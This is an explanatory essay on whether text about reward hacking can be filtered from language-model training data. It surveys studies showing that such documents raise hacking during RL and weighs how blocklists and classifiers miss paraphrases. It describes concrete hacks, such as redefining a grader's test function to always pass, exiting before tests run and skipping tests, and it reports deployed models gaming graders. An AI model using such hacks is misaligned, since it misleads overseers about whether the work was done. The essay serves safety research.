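# Can reward hacking be filtered out of a language model's training data?

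## What would it mean to filter reward hacking out of training data, and why try?

Reward hacking occurs when an artificial intelligence system in training gets a high score in a way that defeats its developers' purpose in setting up the score. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, do it most visibly when they write code. Some researchers have proposed countering it early by removing text about reward hacking from the documents a model trains on. Whether that could work depends on what a model learns from text, what it later learns from its scores, and how the first affects the second.

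Developers train a language model in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, most of it web pages. Next is midtraining, a shorter stage that uses selected, higher-quality text. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) pretrained fairly small research models on 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and midtrained them on 50 billion more. After these stages, the model can predict text but is not yet a good assistant. It becomes one in post-training, where it learns to imitate good answers and then, usually, goes through reinforcement learning (RL). Developers apply a data filter to the corpus, so filtering is finished before RL starts.

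### Rewards, graders and a simple hack

In RL, the model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or, for code and mathematics, a program that runs tests.

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that finds the largest negative number in a list. The grading program loads the submitted code and then calls a function named "test" to check the answers. The submission can define its own "test" function that always returns "True". This function replaces the real check, so the grader records a pass even though the submission doesn't solve the problem. RL then makes this submission more likely, just as it would a correct solution, because both earn the same reward.

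Models in commercial use have done similar things. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) collects reports of this, including one on OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one by Palisade Research on reasoning models that gamed a chess set-up. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a common form of reward hacking in software repair, in which the model fetches the fix that the project has already published and builds its patch from it. The patch passes the tests but doesn't show that the model can repair anything itself.

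### Why the training text might matter

RL can only strengthen behavior that a model sometimes produces. If the model never overwrites the test function in any attempt, it is never rewarded for doing so. The frequency of hacking at the start of RL therefore matters, and it may come partly from accounts of reward hacking in the training corpus. A model that hasn't trained on such accounts would have to discover the hack by chance. Filtering aims to make hacking so rare at the start of RL that the model doesn't discover it before the run ends.

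Developers already apply the same reasoning to information about weapons. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* starts from the premise that a model without knowledge of bomb-making is little use to someone trying to build a bomb, even if it never refuses a question. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed weapons information from the pretraining data of Anthropic models.

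Another worry has more to do with a model's expectations than its knowledge. A model learns in post-training that it is an AI. If the corpus is full of AIs that cheat, the model may predict that an AI in its position cheats, and then cheat itself. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and their models made fewer misaligned choices on a questionnaire when text about AI was missing from the corpus. For the term, they draw on the writing of Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher, but Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as calling the effect still "pretty hypothetical".

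### Anthropic's two sets of documents

The experiment that most often motivates the proposal came from Anthropic in January 2025. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether text that only discusses reward hacking can change how often a model does it. Such a change would be an example of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from its training documents and uses it when those documents are not in the prompt.

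They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two collections of fictional documents in the style of pretraining text. The pro-hacking collection described a Claude that always reward hacks when it gets the chance, trained by a company whose RL environments are easy to exploit. In the anti-hacking collection Claude never reward hacks, the environments are secure, and doing what the user wants is the best way to earn reward. Neither collection contained a demonstration of a hack. The researchers then continued the training of several pretrained models on one collection or the other, 149.9 million tokens of pro-hacking text or 92.3 million of anti-hacking text, three times over. (The difference in size probably matters little, since most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens or so.)

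The researchers used three measures. The main one used model-written requests designed to be slightly tempting, such as a request for a highly persuasive review of a phone based on its specifications. A classifier judged whether the answer exaggerated the phone's features or played down its faults. The second measure was political sycophancy, meaning whether the model shifts its answer towards views the user has just stated. The third was whether the model overwrote the test function in a Python exercise. In each case, the researchers gave the model a scratchpad for its reasoning and told it that no overseer would see the scratchpad, so they could also count how often the reasoning focused on getting reward.

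On the tempting requests, before any post-training, the two most capable models moved like this:

| Model and measure | Before the documents | After pro-hacking documents | After anti-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

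The pattern did not hold for every model. Pro-hacking documents failed to raise hacking in the model labelled L, and the researchers could not explain why. Anti-hacking documents failed to lower it in the smallest model, which had trouble staying on topic. The measure is also loose, because an innocent answer could meet some of its criteria, such as pretentious language in a description of a painting. Overwriting tests is clearer evidence of hacking, but it was very rare. After a short round of RL that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on pro-hacking documents tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model trained on no such documents and 0.01% for the one trained on anti-hacking documents. Only the pro-hacking model succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

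Realistic post-training removed most of this. Hu and colleagues tried supervised training on conversations and, separately, RL towards helpful and harmless behaviour. Test overwriting fell to zero, or to within error of zero, under every scheme. The rise in deceptive behaviour also disappeared, except in one variant of the RL, where deceptive reasoning was at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. The effects that remained were milder, namely some sycophancy and slight increases in ordinary reward hacking, some of which may be noise. The benefit of the anti-hacking documents lasted through RL but not through supervised training.

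A side experiment in the same study is closer to the situation a filter would have to handle. The researchers took some models that showed very little reasoning about reward after supervised training for helpfulness, and trained them with RL in a toy environment whose grader accepted both hacks and honest solutions. All the models hacked more afterwards, and the increase did not depend on whether they had been trained on pro-hacking documents. But the models that had been trained on those documents reasoned about reward far more than the others, so the documents had a lasting effect that supervised training hid and RL brought out.

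The researchers call the work preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. They also note that they used an unnaturally large amount of text on one subject, all at the end of pretraining, which makes the text's claims more salient than they would be in an ordinary corpus.

Hu and colleagues deliberately made both collections mention reward hacking about equally often, to separate the effect of what the documents claim from the effect of the topic's vocabulary. A filter aimed at the topic would therefore delete both collections, including the text that made models hack less. The study also didn't remove any text; it added documents to models that had already finished pretraining. The results show that text can shift the behaviour, but they are at best indirect evidence about what a model would do if the text had never been there.

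### Does a head start lead to more hacking?

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested what happens when a model trains on such documents before going through RL that it can actually exploit. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find and fix flaws. They then ran RL on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that hacking was the practical way to pass. The model trained on the documents learned to hack faster and more reliably than the model without them, and nearly every run showed hacking after 10 to 15 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the documents supplying both knowledge of the hacks and approval of them.

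The case for filtering predicts this head start, but there are two reservations. The prompt hinted at the available hacks for both groups, so the comparison group also had some information about them. And in both groups, the runs that learned to hack ended with a hacking rate of nearly 100%. The documents affected how soon and how reliably runs learned to hack, but not the final rate among those that did.

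In the same study, as models learned to hack, they also did worse on tests for broader misconduct, such as fabricating evidence against a colleague. Models that never learned to hack showed no such decline. Other researchers had already found this kind of spread, which is called emergent misalignment. A filter that kept models from learning to hack might therefore prevent broader misconduct as well as bad code.

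A low starting rate of hacking may help less than the argument suggests. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 RL runs on programming problems with two small Qwen models, and records the step at which at least half of a model's tries were hacks. A model with a higher rate of hacking before RL sometimes took much longer to reach that step, while a model that hacked very little at first could find the exploit and amplify it quickly. The timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of tries per problem, and it varied between runs with identical recipes. So a filter that only made hacking rarer before RL might not even delay it. The filter would have to make hacking so rare that a long run with many tries never finds it.

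A direct test would be to pretrain two models that differ only in whether text about reward hacking was filtered out of their data, then give both the same RL training with rewards they can exploit. No such test appears to be public.

### What exactly would the filter remove?

The idea of removing such material from training data grew out of a broader fear that a model might deceive its overseers. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* argues that, to behave well only when observed, a model must know that it is a model in training, how training changes it, how deployment differs from training, and what its overseers look for. A model almost certainly could not work all this out from scratch, the essay argues, so removing the material would be an easy way to improve safety. The crude version of the proposal drops the LessWrong and Alignment Forum websites,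 where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, along with machine-learning papers from the preprint server arXiv. The author guesses that this would catch about 80% of the relevant material. When readers objected that removing whole sites was too crude, the author agreed that a language model could rank documents by topic instead.

Removing text about reward hacking can mean at least three different things, and much of the disagreement about filtering depends on which one is meant.

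**Particular hacks** are methods such as overwriting the test function, exiting the program before the tests run, or recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. A model can use one without any notion of reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that has picked up the habit of marking difficult tests "skip" and never reasons about how anyone will score its work. Text that explains such methods is mostly about programming.

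The general idea behind reward hacking is that an agent may pursue a measure instead of its purpose. Anthropic describes this as satisfying the letter of one's training but not the spirit, and gives the well-known example of an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game in which checkpoints gave points. It went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Someone who knows this story would not know how to cheat a Python grader, but would know that it might be worth looking for a way. The documents of Hu and colleagues conveyed reward hacking at this general level, since they contained no demonstrations.

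Documents can also give a model **the knowledge that it is itself trained on a reward**. Hu and colleagues' documents did so, because they made claims about Claude and about Anthropic's own environments. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, studied this more or less in isolation as reward-seeking, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and another authority, such as the company's leadership, preferred a different one; the other set reversed the preferences. The gap in behaviour between the copies shows whose wishes the model follows. In checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, the gap in the grader's favour grew as RL went on, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero.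 Documents about a grader can evidently steer a model like that, but RL made the model so responsive to them, and filtering documents doesn't change the RL.

Filtering out one of these targets can leave the others in place. A corpus with every mention of AI graders removed could still contain the boat race, and if that were removed too, it could still contain all the documentation needed to exit a program early. Of the three, the knowledge that the model is trained on a reward looks the easiest to locate, because the literature on it is fairly small and specialised. But removing it would do the least to stop a habit like skipping tests.

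### Two ways for the idea to get through

A filter removes the documents it flags, but the idea of reward hacking can remain in the rest of the corpus in two ways.

Paraphrase leakage occurs when a filter misses documents that express the idea in other words. A list of forbidden phrases that includes "reward hacking" will miss a newspaper column about the boat that did not finish its race, even though any reader could point to the idea in the column. The removal essay argues for erring on the side of cutting too much because a fair number of documents will "evade our net".

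In reconstruction, no permitted document states the idea, but the model forms it by combining things the documents do state. Suppose a model has learned from one source how test programs work, from another that a later definition replaces an earlier one, and from a third that salespeople on commission sell whatever earns them commission. It then has the parts of a reward hack without having seen one. Whether models actually combine such parts is an empirical question. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans reports a related effect, in which models combine individually harmless training examples and infer from them a much broader character or worldview. That effect concerns a model's character more than its methods, so it is evidence about reconstruction only by analogy. The removal essay concedes that reconstruction is possible, at least for a superintelligent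 system, but argues that an imperfect filter is still worth its low cost.

Paraphrase leakage and reconstruction call for different remedies. A better filter can reduce paraphrase leakage by improving recall, the share of target documents it catches, though it will usually remove more innocent text too. Better recall does not help against reconstruction, because even a filter with perfect recall would leave in every document that the model used. To prevent reconstruction, a developer would also have to remove the ingredients, which for reward hacking include ordinary explanations of how to write and test a program.

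## How do keyword and classifier filters work, and what gets past them?

Developers who filter pretraining data for safety seldom publish enough to show how well the filter works. EleutherAI did in *Deep Ignorance*, releasing its code and reporting the filter's compute use and some of its errors. The filter targeted biothreat proxy knowledge, which is fairly harmless biology that stands in for knowledge useful for biological weapons. It combined a blocklist and a classifier. A filter for reward hacking could do the same, so the biology filter is a useful example of what each part does and misses.

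### A blocklist followed by a classifier

EleutherAI began with a collection of 24,453 papers that contain the proxy knowledge and another of 66,360 general biology papers. To build the blocklist, the researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, list specialised terms from the first collection (from 15,231 of its papers, according to the appendix) and leave out words common in ordinary text. The model then checked whether each term by itself pointed to biological risk. Finally, the researchers kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in the first collection. The finished blocklist has 6,178 terms, some of which, such as "filoviruses" and "phage library", are more helpful than others, such as "bioinformatics".

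A program searches every document for these terms. Documents that contain two or more of them go on to the classifier, and the rest stay in the corpus without further checks. (One sentence in *Deep Ignorance* implies a threshold of more than two terms, but the rest of the text, including the appendix on the pipeline, gives two or more.) About 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents met the threshold.

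The classifier is ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that EleutherAI trained on 198,184 documents to score text for the topic. A classifier trained only on scientific papers would have worked poorly on web pages, so EleutherAI also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and had Llama label about 75,000 web pages. The classifier scores a long document in chunks, and the pipeline removes the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold.

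EleutherAI set that threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a slight resemblance to the target was enough for the classifier to flag a document. The two stages together then removed 4.96% of the midtraining documents. With a threshold of 0.5, they removed 2.02% of the midtraining documents and 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes every document that the blocklist flags. Their "weak" filter does the same in pretraining but uses both stages in midtraining.

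Applying both filtering stages to both corpora, including the preparation, took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About half of that went into generating the rewritten papers, and less than a third into running the classifier. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

The blocklist reduces the computation needed for filtering. Llama 3.3 70B is much better at reading text than ModernBERT, but by EleutherAI's rule of thumb (two operations per parameter for each token read), running it on all 550 billion training tokens would take about two and a half times as much computation as the researchers used to train their model. The ratio would be smaller for a developer training a much larger model, but there would still be a strong incentive to use a quick test to select which documents get a careful reading.

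### What the blocklist's recall figure measures

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are real targets. Unlike recall, it falls when a filter removes more documents by mistake. In EleutherAI's tests, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. When the researchers added web pages to the test set, precision fell to 44% while recall stayed at 98%.

The test that found 98% recall could hardly have detected paraphrases getting past the blocklist. Most of its target documents were papers or rewritten papers, and the model that wrote the lecture and article versions was told to keep all technical terminology. EleutherAI chose the web pages from those the blocklist had already flagged, so none of them could count as a miss. The 98% figure therefore measures how well the blocklist catches specialist text in specialist vocabulary, and is little evidence of how well it catches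 text that makes the same points in plain words.

Llama judged about 8,500 of the 75,000 flagged web pages to be real targets, which suggests a precision of roughly 11% on ordinary web text. EleutherAI doesn't report this figure, which assumes that the pages are a fair sample and that Llama judged them correctly. The researchers did not measure their filters' accuracy on the real corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. They think the false-positive rate is probably high, and they infer that recall was good enough because the filtered models scored poorly on questions about the topic.

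### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a corpus has 500 million documents, roughly as many as EleutherAI's two corpora together. Of these, 50,000 explain reward hacking in standard terms, and another 500,000 express the same idea in other words, like the newspaper column about the boat that circles for points.

The developer first tries a blocklist, which catches 98% of the documents that use standard terms. It also catches 5% of the reworded documents, because a few of them happen to contain listed words. The developer then runs a classifier on every document, and it catches 98% of the documents that use standard terms and 80% of the reworded ones.

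| | Blocklist | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in standard terms left in the corpus | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reworded documents left in the corpus | 475,000 | 100,000 |
| All target documents left | 476,000 | 101,000 |
| Recall over both groups | 13% | 82% |

A developer who tested the blocklist only on documents that use standard terms would report 98% recall without knowing that the true recall was 13%.

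The classifier is far better, but if it also wrongly flags 1% of innocent documents, it would flag about 5 million of them along with 449,000 real targets. Its precision would then be about 8%, mostly because only about one document in 900 expresses the idea.

Low precision may be tolerable because the classifier would delete only about 1% of the corpus, much less than EleutherAI's strong filter did. But the damage depends on which documents it deletes. Wrongly flagged documents tend to be about subjects close to reward hacking, such as software testing, game design and machine learning, and a developer of coding assistants wants to keep those.

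It is harder to say whether 101,000 remaining documents are few enough, because nobody has measured how many a model needs to learn the idea of reward hacking.

Running the blocklist before the classifier, as EleutherAI did, would save computation but lose most of the improvement. The classifier would then score only the 74,000 target documents that the blocklist had flagged. If its catch rates stayed the same, it would confirm about 68,000 of them and release the rest. About 482,000 target documents would stay in the corpus, slightly more than with the blocklist alone, because the classifier can correct the blocklist's false alarms but can't catch documents the blocklist missed. This is a smaller problem in biology, because it is hard to write usefully about a virus without naming viruses, cells and enzymes, whereas a story about someone gaming a target needs no special vocabulary.

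### What filters remove by mistake

EleutherAI's two-stage filter mistakenly removed a news report on oil prices during a wave of Covid infections and a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. To prevent such mistakes, the researchers had told Llama to leave terms that the pandemic had made common, such as "coronavirus", off the blocklist, but "coronaviruses" still appears in a random sample of the finished list. Most of the documents removed from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, also looked like false positives. StackExchange is a large source of programming advice, so a filter for reward hacking would process its documents constantly.

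Word lists can also remove text about some groups of people more often than text about others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven common filters over samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and counted how often each one removed text that named a real person. One filter, which flags any sentence containing a word from a list of offensive words, removed 4.2% of sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. Among people with origins in post-colonial countries or minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men.

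Quality filters had the opposite bias. One that keeps pages resembling those recommended on Reddit removed 44.6% of the text naming Western men and 33.1% of the text naming Western women. A second word list, made up of hate speech terms, removed less than 1% of the text for every group, so the effect of filtering by word list depends heavily on the list.

These figures count every removed sentence, including some that presumably were abusive. But a list that matches single words can't distinguish an insult from a news report about one. A list for reward hacking would have similar trouble with words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "loophole", which also occur in security bulletins, sports pages and tax advice. EleutherAI's rule requiring two terms reduces the problem but misses any document that uses only one.

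### Filtering documents or tokens

Some of this waste comes from deleting whole documents. A long post about programming may mention in one sentence that a game-playing program found a way to farm points. A document-level filter has to either delete the whole post or keep the sentence.

A model can learn from fragments like these. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents in 2019. Some of the documents contained a few words of French, as when an English speaker declares, "Je ne suis pas un imbecile", and GPT-2 learned some basic French from them. Filtering whole documents by language would have left these fragments in place, unless the developers had been willing to delete a lot of ordinary English too.

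Rathi and Radford propose filtering tokens instead. Their classifier marks unwanted tokens, which they then either mask or remove. In loss masking, the model still reads the marked tokens as context, but training ignores its errors (the loss) in predicting them. Removal also replaces the marked tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. Masking keeps the remaining text coherent, though the model might still learn something from reading the marked tokens.

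The researchers treated medicine as the unwanted topic and biology as the neighbouring one to protect. They filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens and trained models with 521 million parameters on the results. When both methods made models equally worse at predicting medical text, token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering. They also found that a weak classifier can still filter effectively if the developer lowers its threshold, which catches more unwanted text but also removes more harmless text, and trains the model with enough computation.

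For reward hacking, token filtering would help most with passing mentions. A developer could cut the sentence about farming points and keep the advice around it. Token filtering is less suited to an idea that takes a whole story to express. Unlike French, which is present in particular words, the idea in the column about the boat isn't contained in any single phrase. To remove it, a token filter would have to mark most of the column, and its classifier would still have to recognise what the column was about.

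### How rewording gets past a filter

The worked example assumed that a blocklist catches only 5% of reworded documents. No one has measured this rate for reward hacking, but developers face a closely related problem when they try to remove the questions in public tests, known as benchmarks, from their training data. They do this because a model that has trained on the questions gets a misleading score. They usually search for a run of words that a training document shares with a question.

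Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how easily rewording defeats it. They had a language model reword benchmark questions without changing their meaning. In one arithmetic problem, ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day". The researchers then tested several detectors on pairs of questions, half of them matching and half random. They scored each detector by F1, which combines recall and precision and runs from 0 to 1. The results for questions on US history were these:

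| Detector | Original wording | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of ten words | 0.816 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity search, English model | 0.980 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Similarity search, multilingual model | 0.990 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Similarity search, then a language model's judgement | 1 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

A similarity search turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for texts with similar numbers. It works well in some cases and fails in others, partly because no single similarity cut-off suits every subject. Asking a strong language model such as GPT-4 to judge the closest matches worked in all of these cases.

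The zeros in the first row overstate the problem somewhat, because the rewording procedure checked its output with a detector of this kind and tried again if the detector found a match. People who write about reward hacking in their own words aren't trying to evade a detector. Still, the rewordings taught the models almost as much as the originals would have. After training on reworded questions, Llama 2 13B's score on a benchmark of school mathematics rose from 28.7% to 95.3%.

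In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for rewordings that nobody had planted. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their data. Their targets were semantic duplicates, which are training items that differ from a test question in wording but teach the model enough to solve it. One example is a pair of programs that flatten a nested list in different ways. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces.

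They then applied the published cleaning methods of several model developers to these duplicates. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the methods removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The Olmo team had already cleaned its data, so the easiest matches were probably gone, and the methods would remove more from uncleaned text. Given this, 5% for the invented blocklist doesn't look unreasonable.

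Training on reworded duplicates also raised models' benchmark scores. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on data containing four reworded versions of each of 125 reasoning puzzles per 10,000 examples, about the rate they had estimated for MBPP problems in the Olmo data. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on other puzzles from the same benchmark than models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the comparison model getting worse. In a separate experiment, training on text on similar topics that did not duplicate the puzzles barely changed the scores.

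That second result is encouraging for filtering because it suggests that a developer might need to remove only restatements of an idea and could leave the surrounding topic alone. But the benchmark measured skill at one kind of puzzle, and what counts as a restatement is much less clear for reward hacking than for a puzzle. Even for programming problems, the language model that judged the duplicates missed 30% of the looser CodeForces matches, which the researchers called subsets, although it caught at least 96% of the exact or equivalent ones.

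*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search of the training data for runs of eight tokens shared with benchmark questions, and its developers acknowledge that the search won't find a paraphrased or translated question. NVIDIA used the more thorough approach for the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), with two similarity measures to pick out candidates and a language model to check each one. It removed 20,671 training samples, about 0.09% of the total, which matched 6% of the benchmark questions. But NVIDIA ran this check on post-training data, which is much smaller than a pretraining corpus. It also knew exactly which questions to look for, while a developer filtering out reward hacking has no complete list of the forms the idea can take.

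### Can a classifier recognise an abstract idea?

Ball and Hackemann (2026) are more confident about what classifiers can do. In *Position*, they warn that censors could also use the methods for making AI safe. They write that keyword filters can more easily remove particular facts or historical events, whereas model-based filters "can excise more abstract concepts or viewpoints". If they are right, a classifier could remove the idea of reward hacking as well as its vocabulary.

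Ball and Hackemann don't test the claim. The one experiment they cite alongside it, Chen and colleagues' weapons filter, removed fairly concrete information. As indirect evidence, they note that Western models have censored themselves when users wrote to them in Simplified Chinese, apparently because the Chinese government has so much influence over the text available for training. This suggests that leaving a viewpoint out of the training text can affect a model. But a government that controls publishing can stop text from appearing and promote its own, while a developer has to find the unwanted documents in a corpus that already exists.

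The claim is still plausible in a weaker form. In the benchmark tests, strong language models recognised the same content in different words, and one of them could probably recognise the boat story as reward hacking if asked. Turning this ability into a filter for a whole corpus is difficult. A classifier that takes little compute learns from labelled examples, which someone has to supply. EleutherAI had expert-made biology collections to start from, part of a set of data and tests that reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. A classifier for reward hacking would need a similar collection that included plenty of reworded cases. If its examples came mostly from AI safety forums, it might learn to recognise posts from those forums instead of reward hacking, and let the newspaper column through.

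The people labelling the examples would also have to agree on what counts as reward hacking. Selling whatever earns commission, for example, has the structure of a reward hack. A narrow definition would leave such cases in the corpus, but broadening it to include them would start to remove ordinary writing about work and business.

### Traits that pass through clean data

A filter that judges text by its meaning can't catch a trait passed on through text that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They filtered the lists so that only numbers remained, then trained a "student" model on them. The student became fonder of owls too. A misaligned teacher also passed on its misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations,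 such as 666. So if a developer uses a model that reward hacks to write training data for another model, the second model might pick up the tendency from text that never mentions it.

The effect generally failed to appear when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the signal lies in patterns specific to one model's outputs rather than in meaning that other models could learn from. Text written by people shouldn't carry this signal, and a model pretrained from new random values won't normally share a starting point with the teacher. The risk is mainly in later training, when a developer trains a base model on the outputs of another model built from the same base that has already learned to hack.

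## Where else is the idea of gaming a reward written down?

People wrote about gamed measures long before anyone trained a language model, and most of them never used the term "reward hacking". A filter for the idea would have to deal with their writing too. How much of it the filter would have to remove depends on how much of the idea each text contains. The idea has four parts:

- Pursuit: an agent acts to raise a signal.
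- Gap: the signal differs from the purpose behind it.
- Shortcut: the agent can raise the signal without serving the purpose.
- Self-knowledge: "I am such an agent."

Take the model that overwrites a Python test function. Pursuit is its tendency to do whatever gets a pass. The gap is the difference between a pass and a working program, and the shortcut is the false test. Self-knowledge would be the model's awareness that a grader is scoring its own attempts. Here is a rough inventory of where each part appears:

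| Kind of text | Pursuit | Gap | Shortcut | Self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL textbooks | Yes | Yes | Briefly | Only about agents in general |
| Economics and management | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the agents are people |
| Official statistics and school tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Glitches and speedruns | Yes | Arguable | Yes, in detail | No |
| The boat-racing agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, since it was an AI but not a language model |
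| Artificial evolution | Only as selection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Addiction and brain stimulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accounts of how developers train language models | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |

### Reinforcement learning textbooks

In an RL textbook, the agent pursues reward by definition, because its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The field's reward hypothesis is the stronger claim that every goal or purpose amounts to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to specify the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. If a goal fails those conditions, no reward of this kind can fully express it, so a gap between the reward and the goal is unavoidable. More often, a suitable reward exists but the designer picks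 a different one.

Textbooks warn students about rewards that can be gamed. A common example is a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces as well as for winning, and learns to take pieces even when that loses the game. Textbooks also teach that RL agents find unexpected and sometimes dangerous ways to obtain reward. Some include an old story about a wish that comes true too literally, such as Goethe's poem in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and causes a flood.

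The mathematics alone takes a reader a long way. Textbooks usually define the quantity that the agent maximises as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where each R is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A constant reward R at every step for ever adds up to R/(1 − γ). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a boat gets 100 points for finishing a race, which ends it, or 10 points per step for going in circles. If γ is 0.95, circling for ever is worth 10/0.05, or 200 points. The agent should therefore never finish. A student could work this out from the formula without having heard of the boat that did it, though whether language models join up their training text in this way is a separate question.

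### Pay schemes

Kerr's (1995) *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* updates his 1975 management article. Most of his cases show a gap between the behavior people hope for and the behavior they reward. Universities hope for good teaching but mainly reward published research, and coaches praise teamwork while the money goes to players with impressive individual statistics.

Some cases also include a shortcut. One insurance company cancelled a worker's entire annual raise after three absences in six months. Because it counted absences rather than days, a worker close to the limit who was home ill could stay there until the earlier absence was more than six months old. The rule was meant to improve attendance, but it gave some workers a reason to stay away longer.

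In another example, Kerr only implies that a reward was gamed. Courts in Broward County, Florida, paid psychiatrists $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incompetent and $125 for finding the person competent. Of 598 such proceedings in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity, and Kerr just asks whether the reader is surprised. The figures don't prove that the fees caused the verdicts, since families may bring mostly clear cases to court. A classifier looking for explicit descriptions of gaming might well miss this passage, although few human readers would.

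Kerr's article also comes close to excusing gaming. He calls plagiarism and the trade in term papers "a personally rational response to a reward system which pays off for grades". He isn't recommending either, but a reader learns that a sensible person might cheat under such a system. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the documents that gave models a head start at hacking also presented hacking as acceptable, so this attitude may matter as well as the idea of gaming itself.

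Kerr uses the phrase "reward system" throughout, but a blocklist that included it would also flag medical writing about the brain's reward system.

Boettger and Greer (1994) disagree with Kerr. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, they argue that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be wise. A filter could hardly remove Kerr's article and keep the reply, because the reply has to restate his idea to dispute it.

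### A mathematical model of the same problem

Economists study the problem as one of incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who wants several things from a worker but may be able to measure only some of them. The worker chooses an amount of effort for each task, which the model writes as a list t. This effort costs the worker C(t) and is worth B(t) to the employer. It also produces measurements x, which depend on the effort and on random error. The employer pays a wage

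w = αx + β

where β is a fixed amount and α is a list of bonus rates, one for each measurement.

The worker pursues the bonus by choosing t to maximize the expected bonus minus C(t). B(t) isn't in that formula, and the employer may be unable to observe it at all, which leaves room for a gap between the bonus and B(t). When setting the bonus rates, the employer has to consider how the worker will divide the effort. Higher rates also make the worker's income depend more on luck, and the model subtracts a cost for that risk if the worker is cautious.

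The best-known result concerns workers who must divide their attention between tasks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a teacher on a fixed wage willingly spends ten hours a week preparing lessons and divides them as the school asks between basic skills, which are tested, and encouraging curiosity, which isn't. The value to the pupils is the square root of the hours on basic skills plus the square root of the hours on curiosity, so each extra hour on either is worth less than the one before. If the teacher spends five hours on each, the value is about 4.5.

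Now the school adds a bonus for test scores. The teacher finds an hour of work equally hard whichever subject it goes into, so she can raise her pay without working harder by moving all her curiosity hours to basic skills, and she does. Even if the bonus also persuades her to work 12 hours, the value to the pupils falls to about 3.5. She would have to work 20 hours, twice as long as before, to make up for the loss.

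A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when the test is accurate and the teacher responds strongly to money. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this largely explains why incentive pay is less common than simpler theories predict.

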